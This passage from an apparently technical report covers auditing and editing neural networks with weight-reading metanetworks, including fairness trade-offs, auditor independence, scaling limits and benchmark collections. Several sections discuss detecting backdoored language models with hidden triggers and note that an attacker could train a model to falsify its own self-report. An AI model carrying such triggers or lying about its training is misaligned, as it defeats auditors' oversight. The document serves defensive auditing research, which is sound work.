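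### Choosing λ

At λ = 0.5, an edit that reduces the gap between groups by 0.10 is worth making only if it adds at most 0.05 of drift. Suppose the lender whose model has a gap of 0.15 is considering three edits. The values of d and r are invented, and the last three columns show d + λ·r.

| | d | r | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 0.15 | 0.060 | 0.075 | 0.150 |
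| Edit A | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.058 | 0.070 | 0.130 |
| Edit B | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.076 | 0.085 | 0.130 |
| Edit C | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.080 |

If λ is below 1/3, leaving the model alone gives the lowest total. Edit A is best between 1/3 and 1/2, and edit C is best above 1/2. Edit B is not the best choice at any value of λ.

But the lender's limit was 0.10. Edit A fails it, and of the two edits that pass, B changes the model less. On a graph of d against r, B lies above the straight line from A to C, so a weighted sum can never select it. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but they got a similar trade-off curve when they repeated their fairness experiment with a search method that doesn't have it. An auditor with a fixed limit could also state the problem directly as finding the smallest d for which r is at most 0.10.

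### Replacing counts with something gradients can follow

Training a metanetwork relies on gradients, which don't work on counts. If all the weights on x2 in the distance network shrink by half, the network still has two active inputs. The gradient of r is therefore zero and doesn't show which way to change the weights.

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues solve this by giving each input a switch m between 0 and 1, which multiplies all the input's outgoing weights. The requirement r becomes the sum of the switches. The metanetwork gives each input one score, a, for keeping it and another, b, for dropping it, and the switch is

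m = e^(a/T) / (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T))

T is a temperature. With a = 1 and b = 0, m is 0.73 at T = 1 and above 0.9999 at T = 0.1. A switch at 0.73 doesn't remove an input, so training rounds each switch to 0 or 1 to run the edited network, but uses the unrounded value to calculate gradients. Pruning works the same way, with one switch per weight.

The equalised odds difference counts decisions, so it has the same problem. If a network gives an applicant a 51% chance of approval, it approves them, and a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't alter that decision. During training, this applicant counts as a fraction of an approval, 0.51 at T = 1 or about 0.60 at T = 0.1.

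The softened gap can be very different from the real one. If the network gives every qualified applicant in group A a 51% chance of approval and every one in group B a 49% chance, the softened gap at T = 1 is only 0.02. But the network approves all of the first group and none of the second, so the real gap is 1. An auditor therefore has to measure r on actual decisions.

### Training the editor once

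Solving for the best edit to each model separately would be slow, so Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained graph metanetworks to produce edits. They used two public datasets. The task in Adult is to predict from census records who earns more than $50,000, and the task in Bank Marketing is to predict which of a bank's clients will sign up for a term deposit. For each dataset, they trained 4,000 small networks with different settings and saved each one early in training, halfway through and at the end, which gave them 12,000 networks.

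Training the metanetwork repeats these steps:

1. Take a network with weights θ from the population and turn it into a graph.
2. Let the metanetwork pass messages along the graph in both directions and output a change Δθ for the weights, along with any switches.
3. Build the edited network from θ + γ·Δθ, where γ is a single number that also changes during training and starts at 0.1. Then apply the switches.
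4. Run the original and edited networks on a sample of cases and calculate d + λ·r.
5. Adjust the metanetwork's own weights to reduce this value.

This doesn't require examples of good edits. Once trained, the metanetwork can edit a new network for the same task in a single pass, without seeing any cases. Each metanetwork works for one value of λ, so a user who wants a different balance needs another metanetwork.

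The cases in step 4 came from a small set that the networks hadn't been trained on. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues consider this useful for an outside editor who can't get the developer's training data. The editor still needs a population of networks for the same task. These networks don't have to be accurate, but training them also takes labelled data.

### Results on the three requirements

For each requirement, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues plotted average r against average d for networks left out of the metanetwork's training. A method has the better trade-off curve if it causes less drift at every level of r.

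On data minimisation, the metanetwork beat two baselines on both datasets. The simpler baseline ranks the inputs by importance, measured by shuffling each input's values, and switches off the least important. The other also trains a new network to imitate the original from the remaining inputs. The metanetwork's lead grew as more inputs were switched off. This may be partly because it chooses inputs separately for each network, and networks trained on the same data can rely on different inputs. The imitating networks learned from the same small set of cases as the metanetwork, so a developer with the full training data might get better results from retraining.

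The fairness experiment used only the Adult dataset, with gender as the protected attribute. It compared the metanetwork with four ways of adjusting outputs: ThresholdOpt, which uses different cut-offs for different groups; RejectOption, which changes decisions close to the cut-off; CalEqOdds; and FairCls. The metanetwork had less drift at every gap where they could be compared, and it reached smaller gaps than RejectOption and FairCls.

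That result is less decisive than it looks. *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness* (2023) notes that adjusting outputs often replaces probabilities with yes-or-no decisions. Raising an applicant's approval probability from 90% to 100% adds 0.052 to the drift even though the decision stays the same, so any baseline that returned yes-or-no decisions was at a disadvantage. ThresholdOpt and CalEqOdds also aim for exact equality, so each produced a single point instead of a curve. Cruz and Hardt criticise earlier studies for comparing methods that enforce fairness to different degrees. The curves also show drift instead of accuracy, so they don't show how many more mistakes the edited networks made.

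In pruning, the metanetwork beat random removal, removal by gradient size, and simplified versions of SNIP and Lottery Ticket, two well-known methods. Also changing the remaining weights helped most when few were left. The full versions of the two methods use more iterations and might have come closer to the metanetwork's results.

### Is 0.03 seconds fast?

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues timed each method on networks from the Adult population.

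| Requirement | Metanetwork | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation | 0.03 s | Both baselines about 32 s |
| Fairness | 0.03 s | ThresholdOpt 0.08 s, FairCls 0.17 s, CalEqOdds 0.37 s, RejectOption 4.36 s |
| Pruning | 0.03 s | Random 0.003 s, gradient size 0.02 s, Lottery Ticket 0.05 s, SNIP 0.41 s |

The time saved is substantial only for data minimisation, and the figures leave out the time spent training the population and the metanetwork. If each of the 4,000 training runs took one minute (an invented figure), the population would take about 67 hours of computing. At 32 seconds saved per edit, the metanetwork would have to edit 7,500 networks to recover that time. This might benefit a regulator with thousands of similar models, but not an auditor with only one.

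A smaller population of training networks can be enough. For pruning on Adult, a metanetwork trained on a tenth of the training networks, at most 1,200, beat every baseline except at the ends of the curve. With a quarter of them, it clearly beat every baseline along the whole curve, and using all of them instead of half made little difference. This test wasn't repeated for the other two requirements.

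In *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues compared editing with fine-tuning on ResNet-18 image classifiers. They removed the smallest weights, then either had a metanetwork adjust the rest in one pass or fine-tuned them. Fine-tuning matched the edit after about 10 steps when 80% of the weights remained, 50 steps at 50% and 200 steps at 20%. With only 20% left, editing and then fine-tuning for 1,500 steps lost half as much accuracy as fine-tuning alone. With more weights left, the two approaches ended up equally accurate. For a developer who can fine-tune, the edit is therefore useful mainly as a starting point.

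Other groups have trained similar editors. *Symmetry-Aware Fully-Amortized Optimization with Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2025) uses a metanetwork to replace fine-tuning with a single step. For language models, *EMSEdit* (2025) describes methods in which a second network turns fine-tuning gradients into weight changes. Unlike Kalogeropoulos and colleagues' editor, these methods need an example of the desired answer for each edit to compute the gradient.

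### An average is not evidence about one model

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues propose their method for auditors too. But the metanetwork learns to lower d + λ·r on average, while an auditor has to judge one particular model. Suppose it edits ten networks that each have a gap of 0.15, and nine end up at 0.03 and one at 0.25. The average gap is then 0.052, which is under the limit of 0.10, but one network's gap has grown from 0.15 to 0.25.

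Repairs sometimes backfire like this. Ma and colleagues studied a different requirement, that two people who differ only in a protected attribute get the same decision. One method they tested fine-tunes a network on copies of the records with that attribute changed. On German credit records, this raised the share of people whose decision could depend on gender from 3% to 7%.

ProF repairs a network and proves that the repair worked for a chosen set of people. It takes 100 people from the training data and calculates how far the last hidden layer's values can vary when the protected attribute changes. It adjusts the earlier layers to narrow these ranges. A solver then uses linear bounds, like those in formal verification, to look for the smallest change to the last layer that keeps each person's decision the same across the whole range.

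This worked for all 100 people in each of nine tests on four datasets, including Adult and Bank Marketing. Across the full datasets, the average share of people whose decision could depend on the protected attribute fell from 10.56% to 0.43%, and accuracy dropped by 2.27 percentage points. The proof applies only to the 100 chosen people and their variations, so it doesn't cover the remaining 0.43%.

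Other methods also prove that an edit leaves certain behaviour unchanged. *WARP* (2026) edits one layer of a transformer and proves this for selected texts. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) proves it for whole ranges of inputs, but only in networks with one hidden layer.

A proven repair guarantees that a network meets the requirement, but the network can still give wrong answers. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) defines repair as changing at most k weights so that a property holds for every allowed input. In the flawed distance network, changing the faulty unit's bias from −1.95 to −1.99 keeps y from ever exceeding 1, as required. But the repaired network still returns 1 for the inputs 1 and 1, although the distance between them is 0.

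### Auditing the edited model

An edited network has new weights, so the earlier audit no longer applies to it. If the requirement is a limit on active inputs, the auditor can count them again. To recheck fairness, the auditor needs cases that were not used in the repair.

The number of cases an auditor needs to test depends on how far below the limit the edit brings the gap. Suppose the gap is the difference in approval rates between qualified applicants in two groups, and the model approves 80% of those in group A. If edit B's gap is still 0.09 in testing, the auditor needs about 14,000 qualified applicants in each group for the whole 95% confidence interval to lie below the limit of 0.10. For edit C's gap of 0.02, about 200 are enough. Edit B changes the model less, but few lenders have enough applicants to prove that it complies.

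An edit for one requirement can affect another. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tried 30 combinations of a data-minimisation editor followed by a pruning editor, and got better trade-offs than by combining the best baselines. They didn't combine either editor with a fairness edit. Pruning a network after a fairness edit could widen the fairness gap again, so the auditor should check every requirement after the last edit.

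Kalogeropoulos and colleagues recommend against full automation, particularly where models affect people's lives. They want experts in the field to examine the edited models, weigh the trade-offs and decide whether to deploy them. Choosing λ is one such decision, since no law sets how much drift is acceptable in exchange for a smaller gap.

### When the auditor is also the repairer

An auditor who edits a model and then audits it again is judging their own work. They have a reason to pass it, because a failure would show that their repair didn't work. If they also charge for repairs, they have a reason to fail the model in the first audit. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) calls acting as both auditor and consultant a serious conflict of interest.

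*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by their independence. The lowest grade is self-review, followed by review by a second team under the same management, then by a separate organisation that the audited company pays. The highest grade goes to an auditor whom another party appoints and pays, and who has enforceable rights of access. An outside auditor who signs off on their own edit falls to the lowest grade for that part of the audit.

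Using the same tool for the repair and the check causes a similar problem. A language model that checks its own edit, for example, may make the same mistake twice. Suppose the repair and the check each miss 10% of faults. A fault gets past both 1% of the time if their misses are independent, but 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of the time if the misses have a correlation of 0.5.

Brundage and colleagues recommend borrowing rules from established kinds of auditing, including limits on the other services auditors sell to a client, public disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and a company it audits. They also want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company. Current practice falls well short of this. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published work on auditing whole AI systems, found that most of the audits had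 no external, independent auditor.

In the simplest arrangement, the auditor reports which cases fail and leaves the repair to the developer or another firm. The auditor can still use a learned editor to produce evidence. If an edited copy of a hiring tool has a much smaller gap and nearly the same outputs, the employer will find it harder to argue under New York State's Human Rights Law that no less discriminatory practice would meet its needs, even if nobody deploys the copy.

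## What weight-space learning would have to develop for audits

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues say their editor can only handle networks that all do the same task, such as predicting income from census records, and that they tested it only on simple layered networks. They expect progress in weight-space learning to remove both limits for auditors. An auditor of a large language model would also need a tool that can handle billions of weights, and measurements of how often that tool is wrong.

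### Readers for more than one task

A metanetwork trained only on income predictors doesn't need a description of the task, because the task never changes. One that covers many tasks needs the description as well as the weights. For example, a lender could use the nine weights of the distance network to compare a borrower's stated income with the income on a tax return, and a hospital could use the same weights to compare the ages of two patients. If the requirement is that a model ignores age, the lender's network passes and the hospital's fails.

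A reader for many tasks therefore needs a second input. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues suggest examples of the network's inputs and outputs, which would stand in for the distribution p in r(G, θ, p). They wrote in 2025 that nobody working on metanetworks had solved this problem. A solution would make it much easier to collect networks to train the reader on, because public sites such as Hugging Face hold models for a wide variety of tasks.

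Researchers have since worked on parts of it. *Universal Hypernetworks for Arbitrary Models* (2026) presents a network that generates weights from a description of an architecture and a task, but does not read weights. *CrossGMN* (2026) presents metanetworks that convert the weights of one architecture into weights for another. Kozyra and Bronstein trained a single weight-reading network on many architectures, but all their transformers classify the same collection of images, and they say that transfer to other tasks is untested.

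General-purpose language models come closest, because the auditor can describe the task in the prompt, as Nusrat and Nusrat did with the radiotherapy protocol. The same model could audit a lending network with a different prompt. But in that study Opus 5.5 often failed to clear sound networks, so it was not reliable despite this flexibility.

An auditor who has representative cases to give the reader can already measure error rates by running the network on them. The reader would therefore help only with questions those runs can't settle, such as whether the network has a hidden trigger, or with editing the network. A convincing experiment would train a reader on networks for a hundred tasks and test it on networks for new tasks. The reader should find flaws that running the networks on the same cases misses, and it should do worse when it lacks either the weights or the task description.

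### What transformers add

Transformers have more ways to change the weights without changing the behaviour than simple layered networks do. Each attention head uses two matrices, the query weights Q and the key weights K, to decide how much one token draws on another. In the standard design, they affect the result only through the product Q·Kᵀ, where Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns exchanged. These two versions of a small head have the same product:

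| | Q | K | Q·Kᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Changed | rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) | rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1) | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) |

In general, one can multiply Q by an invertible matrix M and K by the transpose of M's inverse. Unlike reordering or rescaling, this can blend several old weights into each new one. The same freedom applies to the value and output weights, the two matrices that determine what a head passes on.

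*Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) works out these symmetries for a complete language model. Besides the mixing inside each head, they include swapping whole heads and reordering the hidden units of a feed-forward layer, the part of each block that processes tokens one at a time. The features that run through the whole model can also be reordered, but only if every layer uses the same order. The vocabulary can be reordered too, if the tables at the input and the output change together. Wolanowsky and colleagues note that this list leaves out some rescalings.

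Their two graph designs handle attention differently. GMT-GL stores the products of the matrices, so mixing inside a head doesn't change the graph. GMT-P stores the weights themselves and accounts only for reorderings. The table compares them with two other readers. Transformer-NFN is a 2025 design by Tran and colleagues.

| Reader | Handles swapped heads | Handles mixing inside a head | Handles a reordered vocabulary | Works for different depths and widths |
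|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-NFN | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kozyra and Bronstein | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| GMT-P | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| GMT-GL | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

GMT-GL is the most complete but uses the most computing resources. In a model of width 4,096 with heads of width 128, Q and K together have about 1.05 million weights per head, while their product has 16.8 million entries. GMT-GL also can't be used to identify which individual weight someone has altered, because its edges don't correspond to single weights.

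A reader that ignores the order of the vocabulary can't always answer an auditor's question. If a model praises Alice and insults Bob, swapping the two names in both tables produces a model that praises Bob and insults Alice, but the reader must give the same answer for both models. To ask about particular words, the auditor would have to mark them in the graph.

Wolanowsky and colleagues tested the designs on two new populations. One consists of language models with 90,000 to 150,000 weights, each trained on a different mixture of Shakespeare, children's stories and Wikipedia, and the reader had to estimate the proportions. Both GMT designs were off by about 12 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for an earlier graph metanetwork and 20 for a plain reader. That error is still too large for the earlier hospital example, where the developer's claim was only 10 points above the limit.

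The other population has 4,000 models with 3 to 5 million weights each. The team trained all of them on Shakespeare, then fine-tuned half on Wikipedia with low-rank adapters. GMT-GL identified the fine-tuned models with 86% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.956. GMT-P classified individual weights as changed or unchanged by the fine-tuning with 95% accuracy, compared with about 76% for always answering "unchanged". An auditor who has the original model can find the changed weights by subtraction, so this is useful mainly when the original is missing. Every fine-tuned model also had the same kind of extra training on the same text, so GMT-GL and GMT-P may have learned traces specific to that training.

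Kozyra and Bronstein trained their reader on transformers with at most 2.1 million weights and tested it on eight architectures that were not in the training data, with 2.8 to 9.1 million weights. Within each architecture, it ordered 88% of pairs of networks correctly by performance (τ = 0.754). The best earlier reader ordered 79% correctly (τ = 0.580). Each figure comes from a single training run.

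Unlike all these test networks, Llama and many other current open language models use rotary embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on each token's position. The rotation comes between Q and K, so most of the mixing described above would change what the model does. Kozyra and Bronstein's software rejects such models, and the attention formula that Wolanowsky and colleagues analyse doesn't include the rotation. Before auditors could use a metanetwork, researchers would have to show that it stays accurate on a public language model with rotary embeddings, by testing it on a question whose answer they already know.

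### 1.4 million rows

The Weight Oracle that Kabra and colleagues trained reads a network row by row, and its targets of about 2,000 weights have at most about 250 rows each. Meta's Llama 2 7B has 32 layers of width 4,096 and a feed-forward width of 11,008, which gives these counts:

| Matrices in one layer | Size of each | Rows in total |
|---|---|---|
| Four for attention | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,384 |
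| Two into the feed-forward units | 11,008 × 4,096 | 22,016 |
| One out of the feed-forward units | 4,096 × 11,008 | 4,096 |
| All seven | | 42,496 |

The 32 layers have 1,359,872 rows and 6.48 billion weights. The vocabulary tables add 64,000 rows and bring the total to 6.74 billion weights, the model's published size.

An ordinary attention layer compares tokens in pairs, so 1.36 million rows would produce up to 1.8 trillion comparisons per head, versus about 60,000 for 250 rows. The rows are also much longer, with 4,096 weights instead of 8 or 16. The Weight Oracle represents each row with 2,048 numbers, which is too few for 4,096 weights, so some different rows would give the language model the same input. Kabra and colleagues expect their method to require too much computation beyond a few million weights.

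Getting enough example networks is another obstacle. The Weight Oracle learned from about 4,400 networks. Storing that many networks the size of Llama 2 7B would take about 59 terabytes, which is feasible, but no auditor could afford to train them all from scratch. A population of large models will therefore have to consist mostly of fine-tuned copies of a few originals.

Kabra and colleagues suggest compressing the weights, for example by keeping only the strongest directions of each matrix, but they haven't verified that the signs of a flaw would survive. The signs of a faint trigger might well be lost, since the hand-made statistic based on the strongest directions couldn't detect such triggers. Researchers could test a compression method without a reader by compressing models with known flaws, rebuilding them and counting how many of the flaws still occur.

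Grouping units reduces computation without discarding weights at the start. Kozyra and Bronstein's formula gives 1 + L(2h + 1) groups of units that can be reordered independently in a transformer with L layers and h heads per layer. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has only 2,081 such groups. Their reader must still store some numbers for every weight. It completed a training step on a model with 355 million weights using one 80-gigabyte graphics processor. Llama 2 7B has 19 times as many weights. The test used random weights, so it measured only whether the calculation fits in memory.

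### Reading only what fine-tuning changed

Many developers start from an open model and fine-tune it. If the auditor also has the original, the reader needs to process only the difference between the two. A rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind, stores each matrix's update as two lists of numbers. The 224 matrices in Llama 2 7B's layers would need 448 lists, compared with 1.36 million rows for the full weights.

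Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained language models to describe such differences in words. They call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning, and it works as follows:

1. Fine-tune many copies of a model, each on different material, and record a correct description of what each copy learned.
2. Train a single extra adapter so that, when someone adds it to any of these copies, the copy answers a question about its own fine-tuning with the recorded description.
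3. Add the adapter to a new fine-tuned copy and ask the same question.

For one test, they made 4,760 copies, each of which brought up a particular topic, such as basketball, only if the user's message began with a code containing the right three digits. They trained the adapter on 4,660 copies, then tested whether it could name the topics of the remaining 100 without the codes. In another test, they trained each copy on 100 invented news stories based on one headline, and the adapter had to recover the headline. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

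| Method | Qwen3-4B, hidden topics | Qwen3-4B, headlines | Gemma3-4B, hidden topics | Gemma3-4B, headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| Asking the copy without an adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

These are strong results on models far larger than any that a Weight Oracle has read. Putting twenty ordinary questions to the Qwen3-4B copies scored only 1.38 on the hidden topics. The topic adapter also scored 4.58 with a trigger that wasn't used in its training, an invisible character at a random place in the message. But each adapter was nearly useless on the other kind of material. This is a serious weakness because an auditor rarely knows in advance what sort of change to look for.

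The adapters also couldn't recover the triggers. Goel and colleagues trained adapters for five models to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, and none got any of its 100 test cases right. The researchers suspect that finding a trigger is harder than finding the behaviour it sets off. For example, if a program checks a password against a scrambled version of it, someone reading the program can see what happens after a correct entry but not what to type.

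Some audits only need to identify the hidden behaviour. If a bank learns that its chatbot secretly promotes one investment fund, it can reject the chatbot without knowing what triggers the promotion. But every test copy had something to report, so nobody knows how often the adapter would produce a false topic for a copy with nothing to report. The method also can't reveal flaws that were already in the original model. And the auditor has to rely on the model's description of itself, which an attacker might train the model to falsify.

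A Weight Oracle is separate from the model under audit and doesn't need the original model. A good next test for either approach would be to query a single adapter about a mix of real fine-tuned models, each with several changes at once, and copies with harmless changes.

### What the theorems prove

A reader may fail because it learned badly or because its design is incapable of the right answer. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) studies what readers that respect the reordering of hidden units can compute in principle. Its results cover simple layered networks of one fixed architecture. If a continuous quantity depends only on what the network does, such as its highest output over an allowed range of inputs, then for any tolerance some reader of this kind can estimate it to within that tolerance for all weights in a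 bounded range. The highest output is 1 for the sound distance network and 5 for the flawed one, so a reader accurate to within 1 could tell them apart.

Quantities that depend on the weights themselves, such as their total size, require the extra assumption that no two units in the same hidden layer have exactly the same bias. The distance network violates this assumption because h1 and h2 both have a bias of zero, but ordinary training rarely produces exactly equal biases.

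An editor that must return a network the same size as the original can't make every possible change to the network's behaviour, since a small network may lack the capacity for a new check. Dayan and colleagues let the editor return several networks and combine their outputs, which improved results on a standard image-editing task by up to 34%.

None of this establishes how large the reader must be or how many example networks it needs, which are the questions that matter to auditors. The theorem doesn't conflict with the earlier results on hard proofs and undetectable triggers, because the reader it proves to exist could be far too large to build.

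*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of test inputs, or probes, needed to fully determine what a network does depends on the functions inside it. Some networks use only analytic functions, which are so smooth that their values in any small region determine them everywhere. For these networks, 2q + 1 randomly chosen probes are enough, where q is the number of weights. Any two networks of the same design that agree on all the probes agree on every input.

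For networks that use max(0, …), no finite number is enough. Suppose the probes include 0.4 and 0.5 but nothing between them. The network

y = 1000·max(0, x − 0.42) − 2000·max(0, x − 0.45) + 1000·max(0, x − 0.48)

returns 30 at x = 0.45 and zero everywhere outside the range from 0.42 to 0.48. The probes can't distinguish it from a network that always returns zero. Whatever probes the auditor chooses, someone can build such a network around them.

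A weaker guarantee is still possible with enough random probes. Any network that agrees with the audited one on all of them is probably close to it on average. But closeness on average is little help against a trigger. If all input pairs are equally likely, the root-mean-square difference between the sound and flawed distance networks is only 0.07, even though their outputs differ by 5 at the worst point.

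Many current language models use analytic functions, but that doesn't make the theorem practical for auditors. Llama 2 7B would need about 13.5 billion probes, which would be arbitrary lists of numbers rather than texts. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. In these models, a unit that is "off" still outputs a small value. With Llama's smooth function, z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an input of −40 gives about −0.0000000000000002. In theory an auditor could detect the unit from this value, but a computer working with 16-bit numbers will usually round it away when adding it to other values.

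Probes reveal more if the auditor also records the hidden activations. A unit with d inputs has d weights and one bias, so d + 1 suitable probes give enough equations to solve for all of them. For simple layered networks with suitable smooth functions, Sarangi and colleagues show that one probe more than the width of the widest layer is almost always enough. For models made only of attention layers, the number of probes is d(2h + 1) + 1, where d is the width and h the number of heads. At Llama 2 7B's dimensions, that would be 266,241 probes. The proof doesn't cover feed-forward or normalisation layers, so it doesn't yet apply to a complete language model.

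An auditor who can record every activation normally has the weights already, so doesn't need to reconstruct them. The activations are useful in practice because they give a learned reader better input. HiddenProbe, the reader that Sarangi and colleagues built on this idea, predicted the accuracy of small transformers with a τ of 0.920 on handwritten digits and 0.916 on news articles, compared with 0.911 and 0.914 for the best weight-based readers. Experiments that varied the number of probes used between 16 and 256.

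A reader may fail to learn to use the information it is given, even when that information is sufficient. Cha and colleagues trained readers on 600 networks that each store a handwritten digit. One reader received all the hidden activations and the weights needed to turn them into the stored picture, and it named the digit correctly 38.7% of the time. When ordinary code computed the picture for the reader, the score rose to 81.5%. A theorem relating the number of example networks to the error on new ones would help auditors. Until someone proves one, researchers can measure how the error falls as the number of examples grows, and report that curve along with the final score.

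### Collections of flawed and sound models

An auditor can't judge a reader without models whose flaws are already known. Several collections from earlier sections, and two from this one, supply part of what is needed:

| Collection | Models | Known flaws | Sound models included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI | Image, language and cybersecurity networks | Hidden triggers | Yes |
| The public adapter collection used to test Z-PEFT | 13,300 adapters | Hidden triggers | Yes |
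| AuditBench | 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B | 14 hidden behaviours | No |
| Nusrat and Nusrat's radiotherapy networks | 21 in the main series | Six kinds of flaw | Three |
| Goel and colleagues' hidden topics | 4,760 fine-tuned copies | Hidden topics with triggers | No |
| Wolanowsky and colleagues' fine-tuning set | 4,000 small language models | None; half are fine-tuned | Not applicable |

In the large collections that include sound models, the only flaws are triggers. Wolanowsky and colleagues call their tasks small-scale stand-ins for auditing questions, and fine-tuning isn't a flaw in itself.

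The most urgent need is for more sound models. Under the 3/n rule, it takes about 300 of them to confirm a false-alarm rate below 1%, and 3,000 to confirm one below 0.1%. Using fine-tuned copies makes these numbers practical. Goel and colleagues produced more than 13,000 adapters for their two tests, so a university group should be able to produce 3,000 harmless ones.

Some of Nusrat and Nusrat's pilot networks and some of TrojAI's clean ones had flaws that nobody intended, so the builders of a collection need to check a model before labelling it sound. They can confirm soundness with a formal proof for small networks, but for language models they can only test thoroughly and state what they tested. The sound and flawed models should also come from the same range of training settings, or a reader can score well by recognising the learning rate.

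Catching new kinds of flaw needs a separate test, in which the number of kinds matters more than the number of models. Testing a reader on a thousand models with the same type of trigger gives little evidence that it would catch another type. Suppose researchers leave one kind of flaw out of training at a time, and the reader catches every kind it hasn't seen. With 14 kinds, as in AuditBench, that result would show with 95% confidence only that the reader would catch more than about 81% of new kinds. Showing more than 90% takes 29 kinds, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Both figures assume that the kinds in the collection are typical of those an auditor will meet, but attackers have good reason to invent unusual ones.

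If the whole collection is public, developers will tune their readers to it, and attackers will learn which traces to hide. A neutral body could publish one part for training and keep the other secret, as TrojAI did with its test networks. Developers would have to fix the alarm threshold before the test. If a reader then raised no alarms on 300 sound models in the secret part, and found most of the flaws of kinds absent from the public part, it would have a better record than any weight reader described here.
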